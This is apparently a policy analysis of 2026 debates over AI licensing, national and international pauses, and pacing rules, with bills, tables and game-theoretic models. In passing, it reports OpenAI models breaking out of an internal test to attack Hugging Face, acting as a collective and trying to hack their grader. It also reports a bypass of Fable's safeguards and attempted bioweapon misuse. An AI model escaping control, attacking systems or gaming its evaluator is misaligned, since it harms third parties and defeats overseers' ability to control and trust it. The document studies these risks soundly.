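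Amodei had also come to think that biological risks might soon follow the cyber ones, with risks from autonomous AI not far behind, so he saw the danger as closer, though roughly on the schedule he says he expected. He also admits that the earlier measures had "felt like all that was possible", and he found policymakers more willing to act in 2026. Part of the change may therefore reflect what he thought was politically achievable. The essay is his own retrospective account, and he heads the company that built Mythos, so it can't show how much each reason mattered. It gives the least support to the explanation that his overall estimate of the risk had risen.

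Amodei wrote that AI might soon look less like an aircraft and more like nuclear material that could be used in weapons, and that governments might then need tougher rules. He declined to propose such rules in June 2026, when he thought they were as hard to design as testing rules had been in 2024. Three months later he was calling for a global slowdown.

The evidence from Mythos could also persuade people who think extinction is very unlikely, because a wave of attacks on banks and hospitals would be bad enough to justify requiring approval before release. People in Washington were persuaded in roughly this way.

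### The restrictions of June and July 2026

The Trump administration came into office opposed to AI regulation. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying an order under which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. Trump withdrew an ambitious draft, saying he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership, according to the Hoover Institution.

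The order he signed on 2 June set up a voluntary review. Developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the review covered. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the section on this review authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

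Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department instead used export controls to order Anthropic to block access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the order as the first known American use of export controls of its kind. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request, without such an order.

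| Model | Restriction | Basis | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Withdrawn from all customers | Export control directive | 12 June to about 1 July, then a gradual return |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Withdrawn from all customers | Export control directive | Small group of defenders readmitted on 26 June, US organisations by about 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved organisations only | Government request | 26 June until the administration cleared a broad launch, reported on 8 July |

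The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger. According to MLex (2026), Anthropic later said that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) made an argument about marginal risk, saying that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It added that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such techniques, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

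Fable returned under conditions, and Commerce's own AI laboratory tested Fable's new safety filter, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. OpenAI's customers had even less guidance, since the administration published no list of approved organisations and nobody could apply to join it. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" and hoped for wider access within weeks.

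In mid-July CNBC learned that the administration had also begun choosing which companies would get early access to new models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration provided approvals, according to a repost of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

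Some of the strongest critics favour a power to block models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, but objected that one president could now decide in secret who got the most powerful models. In its hypothetical example, a government lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but denies it to the Democratic National Committee. It proposed a law giving the executive temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

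Others doubted that such a power would do much good. The consultancy RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) took the danger seriously but estimated that other frontier models were at most a few months behind and open models less than a year behind, so a ban could only delay the problem.

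The summer's restrictions had no published standard, deadline or route of appeal, so they are weak evidence of how licensing under a proper statute would perform. But they show that a government opposed to licensing on principle can adopt something close to it within weeks, once officials see a capability that frightens them.

### Whether the objections depend on a low estimate of the risk

Critics often fear that licensing would protect the largest companies. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief by Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing could burden smaller developers most, hinder useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich firms. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the think tank AEI, similarly predicts that licensing could become a "competitive moat", but also says that the risks of powerful AI are real. This objection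 doesn't depend on a low estimate of the risk. As with limits on open weights, it mainly adds to C, so it will usually matter less to someone who thinks catastrophe is likely.

Anthropic's financial thresholds would spare small companies much of the burden, but they would also exempt a startup with little revenue and a modest budget that built a dangerous model. Legislators who use a threshold based on company size therefore have to trade off protecting competition against covering every dangerous developer.

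A second worry about power concerns the government. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions, which could eventually include limits on speech. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% can share this worry, and has an extra reason to if the most powerful models are about to become even more powerful. Court review and a short list of permitted grounds for refusing approval would reduce the danger, though they would also slow the agency down.

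Immature tests are harder to fix by drafting a better law. Schneier on Security states that "we have no technical mechanisms to verify the integrity of an AI system". Anthropic wants the tests to carry legal force, but acknowledges that evaluation is a young discipline and that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist.

How much bad tests matter depends partly on how common dangerous models are. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. If one model in fifty is dangerous, then out of 1,000 models the test stops 16 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones, so about six refusals in seven are mistakes. If one in five is dangerous, it stops 160 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, so only a third of the refusals are mistakes. Bad tests are therefore a weaker objection to licensing when the estimated risk is higher, and weaker still if each dangerous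 release could kill millions, because stopping 16 such releases may then justify 98 mistaken refusals.

But if no test can show that a model is safe, a very worried person may conclude that nobody should release more capable models until one can. A licensing authority that set its standard high enough would in practice impose such a pause. Anthropic made the same point about Fable, but as an objection, when it said the government's standard would stop all new releases.

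The objection that the state lacks the capacity to run a licensing system doesn't depend on a low estimate of AI risk either. Stanford HAI's brief points out that licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear standards, which would take months or years to establish. Critics can also point to the summer, when, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), nobody, including the administration itself, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The objection does depend on timing, because someone who expects the danger next year has less use for a new agency and more use for emergency powers.

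The last objection is that the law would rely on computing power, which is only a proxy for danger. Anthropic expects that developers may come to need less of it to train a dangerous model, in which case a fixed threshold would miss more and more dangerous models. According to CSIS, the European Union uses lower thresholds than the American state bills and can also designate smaller models directly. But direct designation again requires good tests and trusted officials.

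Release may also be the wrong trigger for requiring approval. In July, OpenAI models broke out during an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. Nolan reported that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. A rule requiring approval before public release would not have covered the prototype. This objection is stronger if the risk from loss of control is high, because the most dangerous period may come while a model is still inside the laboratory. It applies less to misuse, since most criminals can't use a model until a company releases it or someone steals it.

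### Proposals in Congress

The first bills of the summer stopped well short of licensing. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. As introduced, it required audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that varied by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

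The attack on Hugging Face had by then led to a blunter proposal, a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft with a similar power to block unsafe models. The draft would also create a legal duty of care for AI companies, but it would override state AI laws. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

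By early December there were three stronger proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Rule on release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
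| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

Only the MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would create full licensing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, so it could have covered OpenAI's research prototype. It would also go beyond licensing into pacing by letting officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

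Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. It is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor is a Republican. Any bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. Without waiting for a statute, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

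## Pauses and slowdowns

A licensing authority can slow AI development only by refusing one model after another. Other proposals would pause or slow development directly. People with the same risk estimate often disagree about these proposals, because the value of a pause or slowdown depends on how rivals respond, how well inspections work and what researchers could do with the extra time.

### Halts and pacing

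In a unilateral halt, one company or country stops regardless of what the others do. OpenAI's decision to pause parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face was a small example.

A coordinated halt needs several developers or countries to stop together. In the *Summary* of its governance research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger of extinction from AI, describes a route in which countries first build an "off switch", the means to monitor and restrict AI, and may later use it to impose a moratorium. Someone who opposes a halt today could still support building the switch.

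A conditional halt starts only when a warning sign appears. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out such a scheme for AI companies. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work. They all resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Someone who thinks the danger is small can accept this more easily than an immediate halt, because they expect pauses to be rare.

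Pacing lets AI development continue at a slower rate. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide.

Some plans combine these approaches. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, has the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Companies would have to be open about "everything but the model weights", as Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, put it in Axios' *First look*.

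### Four ways to pace American laboratories

The AI Futures Project also drafted rules that the US government could impose without waiting for China. It called the rules tentative, having spent about a week on them after laboratory employees published their "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July 2026.

| Option | Example | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Companies use 100% of their computing power to serve outside customers | That no computing power trains or improves models |
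| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | How companies divide their computing power, and what they publish |
| Lag | Companies may use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk cap | Each company stays below 1% existential risk per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

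The full pause is a stopgap that needs almost no preparation. Companies would keep earning money from their existing models, but they might stockpile training data.

The minimum shares leave 5% of computing power for making models more capable. Most research mixes safety with capability, so a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. The AI Futures Project would instead make companies publish the results and most of the code of anything they count as safety research. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would then pay for the research and share the benefit with every competitor. The project credits Hubinger with inspiring this idea.

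The nine-month lag would stop a laboratory from using its newest model to build the next one. This would have a large effect if AI began to sharply speed up its own development, and a much smaller one otherwise. People who doubt that such a speedup will happen might accept the rule because they would expect its effect to be small.

The project's best guess in the summer was that a well-run risk cap would be the ideal rule, because it rewards anything that makes development safer, including slower but safer training methods. But a cap of 1% a month is very high. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for a year and a half, the total risk would be about 42%. If the same cap stretched development to two and a half years and the companies still used their full allowance, it would be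 about 60%. A monthly cap therefore limits the total risk only if the companies stay well below it or the dangerous period is short.

### The positions of September 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked as a collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded them. Amodei thought that if a more capable swarm took over the internet, it could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

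His plan has three steps, none of which requires anyone to stop training models. They don't have to happen strictly in order. First, each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, a step Anthropic promised to take immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

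Altman supported pacing on similar terms. He said AI progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, went a little further and wanted international methods for deciding when development should "slow or stop". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News described his view of AI's future as more optimistic, so he may disagree with Amodei about how large the risk is as well as what to do about it.

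On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Bessent objected that China wouldn't pause. In his statement, Coxon also wrote that many colleagues privately feared that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Common Dreams. He left to avoid contributing to the race between Anthropic and OpenAI. His statement is evidence of how some researchers inside the companies see the danger, but it doesn't show which remedy would work. Hubinger, who endorsed the statement, also said that the risk from present models was low, and he stayed at Anthropic.

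The strictest proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who unveiled their bill on 23 September. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it contains:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models
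- penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
- a US policy of seeking similar bans worldwide, including through international agreements and export controls.

Under the bill described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems after the pause. The bill combines a ban on superintelligence, a unilateral national pause and licensing. The pause would end when the regulator was ready, even if researchers had not found a way to control more capable models, so a lot would depend on the standards the regulator set.

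The ban could also apply sooner than its name suggests, because the bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By September, OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, which the company defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A regulator who read the bill's definition broadly might apply the ban to the next generation of ordinary products.

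The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but the idea was popular. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, taken before the sponsors unveiled the text, 68% supported the plan and 25% opposed it. Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

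People with much lower estimates can also support a pause. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House from Michigan, wanted one if there was "even a 5% chance" of a bioweapon, AI-backed authoritarian rule or a rogue AI hacker bringing down the economy. Amodei, who had spoken of a 25% chance that things go very badly, rejects a pause. The two have different events in mind, but that doesn't explain why Lawrence wants the stronger measure at a lower probability, since most of the events he lists are less severe than extinction.

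### From the White House accord to December

On 29 September six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration was not asking them to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Zuckerberg endorsed the layers of auditing and stressed the need for public confidence, and that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

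Some critics wanted someone other than the companies to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public, and he argued against entrusting its chief executive with so much power. This objection, like the one about licensing, doesn't depend on a low estimate of the risk.

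On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law that would limit the speed of AI development. The most specific limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This is a shorter version of the nine-month lag. Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day version itself and delayed one large training run by six weeks.

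In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day version throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they show how much a slowdown's effect can depend on which activity it stops.

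Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, he wanted American development to resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. In the summer, the project's staff had disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should start immediately. By December, they had also turned against basing the pace on judgements of each model's safety, and preferred to limit the computing power used for AI research.

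Most researchers in the survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but Amodei and Lifland would both have been in that majority, so the survey doesn't settle this dispute.

### Whether rivals would follow

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* focuses on objections that someone who accepts the danger of AI could still hold, such as the fear that a rival will take the lead. It sets aside critics who dismiss the danger.

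The AI Futures Project thinks a temporary pause is possible despite this fear. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on American models' outputs and using American discoveries. Racing may not preserve the lead, since US companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills on chip exports and security to protect it.

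Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, put the one-year estimate into a formal model. A follower that starts six months behind advances in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

In the model, the follower closes a share δ of the gap, about 11%, each month by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less left to learn, so the follower slows down and takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. This requires the follower to get 81% of its progress from the leader at first. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, and so does more of its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months.

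Gan chose the model's parameters to match the AI Futures Project's estimate, so the 12-month figure does not independently confirm it. The 81% is more informative because it shows how much China would have to depend on American research for the estimate to hold. Someone who thinks Chinese laboratories make most of their own discoveries should expect an American pause to use up the lead much sooner.

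Gan also found that if the follower races, a monthly risk cap and a lag on research models both lower the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the global chance. They slow the leader mostly near the end, which lets the follower catch up when both have very dangerous systems. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly.

China might also choose to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or stop. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and measures the harm of a catastrophe, C, relative to the benefit of winning safely.

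In a simplified version of the model, the two states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. Racing against a paused rival is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. So if C is above about 2.3, a state does better by pausing when its rival also pauses. If the rival races, pausing gives up the chance of winning without removing the danger. In the full model, the states race if C is low, but if C is high they could settle into either a joint pause or a race, depending on whether they trust each other.

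People who agree on the 15% can therefore disagree about a moratorium if they assign different values to C. Bessent's fear of a Chinese lead implies a low value of C. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, but these are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing think. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The paper shows that self-interest doesn't always favour racing, but it doesn't show that China would stop.

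The US and Chinese governments had had some contact by November. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't commit either side to slow down.

### Whether anyone could verify a pause

Inside one country, auditors working at AI companies could check how the companies use their computing power, and whistleblowers could report cheating. An agreement between countries is harder to check, because a government could tamper with its own equipment or hide data centres from inspectors. The AI Futures Project expects that monitoring devices attached to the hardware would be necessary, and wants governments to develop them in advance.

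The cost of monitoring largely determines how long an agreement can last in Gan's model. Both countries' computing power doubles every six months even while they comply, so a country that started cheating later could reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other less time to respond. The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the agreement, but less than six after two years. Deterring a secret programme then requires more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

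| Variation | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

The pause in *AI 2040* would last five years, much longer than any of these. But Gan assumed the costs of monitoring and the value each country places on cooperation, and presents the figures as a scenario. Even when an agreement is possible, a race is also a stable outcome. Since nobody has measured what monitoring would cost, the table is best read as a reason to invest early in cheap inspections.

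### Whether the extra time would make AI safer

A pause does little good if researchers learn nothing from it. This is why Amodei opposed the 2023 call for a pause. He said that using the models of that time to study the dangers of advanced AI was like experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology. He now thinks that models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the threshold formula, r has risen for any measure that gives researchers more time.

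Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If so, the American lead in AI is too short, and only an international agreement can provide enough time. Amodei and Lifland could give the same odds of disaster if AI development continues at full speed and still disagree about whether a domestic slowdown is enough.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of roughly 1% and to delay AI by no more than 12 months, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the deadline is 30 months.

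Without safety research, the final model would carry a monthly risk about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. In the central case, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work would take about 17 months, which fits within the 30 months. If safety research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the two promises.

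The best rule therefore depends on whether limiting the danger or limiting the delay matters more. A risk cap means a longer delay if research disappoints, while minimum shares of computing power fix the delay and let the danger vary. Someone who most fears a Chinese lead has reason to prefer the shares, and someone who most fears losing control of AI has reason to prefer the cap, even if both estimate a 75% risk from going at full speed.

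Gan also tested a policy of doing a long period of safety research before resuming development. The policy lowered the risk from 75% to 8% when safety research was just productive enough for it to keep both promises. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the same group's guess that regulation could reduce the risk to 40%. The 8% therefore depends on these judgements and isn't separate evidence that a pause would work.

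The result also assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will still protect people from much stronger ones. Amodei denied this about the models of 2023 when he made his comparison with bacteria. The AI Futures Project would rather gain most of the extra time later, when more capable AI systems could help with the research, though developers might then have more dangerous systems on hand while they wait.

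### Computing power that builds up during a pause

The AI Futures Project calls the chips that companies buy during a pause "dry tinder", because developers could suddenly put them all into capability research if an agreement collapsed. To deter this, its 2040 plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

Suppose a laboratory pauses for a year at the start of the 18-month period, then returns to spending half of its computing power on capability research. According to the equations in Gan's two papers, it would have four times as much computing power as before and would finish in about 11 months instead of 18. The pause would delay the most capable system by only about five months, and people would have less time to react to each new model.

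But a regulator could limit the share of its computing power that a laboratory may use after restarting. With an eighth instead of half, the laboratory would repeat the original 18-month schedule and could use the rest for safety. So whether unused chips are a danger or a benefit depends on whether the limits continue after the pause.

Existing treaties offer little guidance on how to end a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examined agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. It recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. A fixed period alone would let developers prepare to rush ahead on the day it ended. Under its proposal, countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four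 months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

### What delay would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who shares that hope will see much more harm in delaying AI than someone who expects cures to come slowly even with powerful AI, for instance because of clinical trials.

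How much customers lose also depends on the kind of pause. If companies had to use all their computing power to serve customers, people would get more use out of existing models, at least for a while, and would lose mainly the better models they would have had later. A pause that moved all computing power into safety research would cut customers off. In Gan's model, under the policy that lowers the risk to 8%, customers lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years but only 13% over five years, because computing power grows so fast that most of the services come near the end. Few governments could expect hospitals and businesses that already depend on AI to go without it for two years.

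## How policymakers confuse the two disputes

When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace in September 2026, American politicians had to decide whether the warnings were true and whether the proposals were any good. Many gave one answer to both questions. Five faulty inferences make this easy. Politicians seldom state them in full, so attributing one to a particular official takes some interpretation. Some officials who seem confused may simply dislike the proposals.

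### Disagreement as a reason to do nothing

People sometimes argue that no measure is justified until experts agree about the risk. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, came close to this argument on 13 September. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling Altman and Amodei on social media, "I don't see what you see in the lab." He said he supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were scary enough, but told them to stop pretending that they needed anyone else's permission.

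This leaves the response to whichever companies are worried. The others would carry on, and Scribner (2026) points out in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* that a company that pauses alone risks falling behind them. Voluntary restraint could therefore fail even if the worried companies were right. Sacks also said that the companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. That is a better argument against new laws, because liability gives companies a reason to be careful whatever the odds of extinction. But it does little to deter a catastrophe that would cause far more damage than the company could pay for, or leave nobody alive to sue.

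Officials who can't see what the laboratories see have a reason to send in outside evaluators with access to unreleased models. Such evaluators would be useful both to an official who fears AI risk and to one who thinks the fear is overblown. The NTIA reasoned in roughly this way in 2024, when it found too little evidence to restrict open-weight models and recommended collecting more.

Waiting for experts to agree can also mean waiting indefinitely. Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, explained why in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004). He began with the 2000 US presidential election, which came down to a few hundred votes in Florida. Better counting techniques didn't end that dispute, so the courts and the political system had to. Sarewitz argued that people still expect science to settle environmental disputes, even though counting couldn't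 settle the election. Nature is complicated enough for each side to find sound research that supports what it already wants. Different disciplines also tend to go with different values, so an ecologist and a plant geneticist may study the same genetically modified crop and worry about different things. More research then gives both sides more to cite. He concluded that politicians have to bring the dispute about values into the open and settle it before science can help much.

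A senator who opposes licensing out of distrust of federal power can likewise say that the science is unsettled, and so avoid having to defend that distrust. But AI differs in an important way from Sarewitz's controversies, which had abundant legitimate evidence, because there is very little evidence on whether AI would escape human control. Koçak and colleagues also found that the experts' arguments about existential risk were mostly about forecasts and causal beliefs, with values playing a small part. Better evidence might therefore help settle the dispute about the danger more than Sarewitz's account suggests, though it would help less with the dispute about licensing.

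### From a grave risk to a particular measure

The opposite mistake is to think that a grave risk justifies whichever measure someone has proposed. The argument leaves out whether the measure would reduce the risk and whether another would reduce it more cheaply.

Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% by calling on senators to meet about the danger. Two weeks later he unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Hubinger's figure is a good reason to act quickly, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a ban, a testing law and tighter limits on what AI agents can access, all of which were under discussion that month.

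Sanders may not have made this mistake. His bill also covered bans abroad, so its sponsors had given some thought to rivals. William Lawrence, the congressional candidate who wanted a pause if there was "even a 5% chance" of disaster, came closer to making the mistake. He named a threshold, which few politicians do, but it makes sense only if a pause would lower the chance of disaster.

People can also use evidence of one danger to argue for a measure aimed at another. *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that "threat actors" had used its models to try to develop biological weapons, and that this added to calls for Washington to halt the rapid advance of American AI. A halt would keep those people from getting a more capable model later, but it would do nothing about the models they had already used. Stronger safeguards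 and checks on customers would address that danger more directly.

The bills before Congress differ in the same way. A proposal by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). These measures could stop a rogue agent on its developer's servers, but they would be much less useful against stolen copies. Another bill, by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Testing can reveal a danger early, but someone still has to act on the result. A legislator certain that the risk was grave would still have to work out which of these gaps mattered most.

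### From an unwelcome measure to an exaggerated risk

On 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson called the industry's fears about AI wiping out humanity overstated. He also said that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", because the United States would then lose its edge to China. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". When a politician both plays down the danger and rejects a measure against it, a reader might suspect that the politician decided the danger was exaggerated because the measure was unacceptable.

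Psychologists call this solution aversion. Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed it in *Solution Aversion* as a partial explanation of why American political parties disagree about scientific evidence. In their climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy to address it. Some participants were given a policy that emphasised government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others were given one that emphasised the free market, for instance through innovative green technology.

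*Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (Duke University, 2014) describes an experiment in which people read a statement about how much temperatures would rise, along with a proposed solution. When the solution was regulation, 22% of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% when it was the free market. Democrats' belief was the same in both cases. An experiment on violent home break-ins found a similar effect among people who favoured gun control, who were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

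These experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each, and only some of the people in the climate study were Republicans. If thirty Republicans had read each version, the margin of error on the 33-point gap would be about 23 points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 points. The gap may also have a less psychological explanation. A Republican who reads a warning next to a carbon tax may conclude that a political opponent wrote both, and so trust the warning less.

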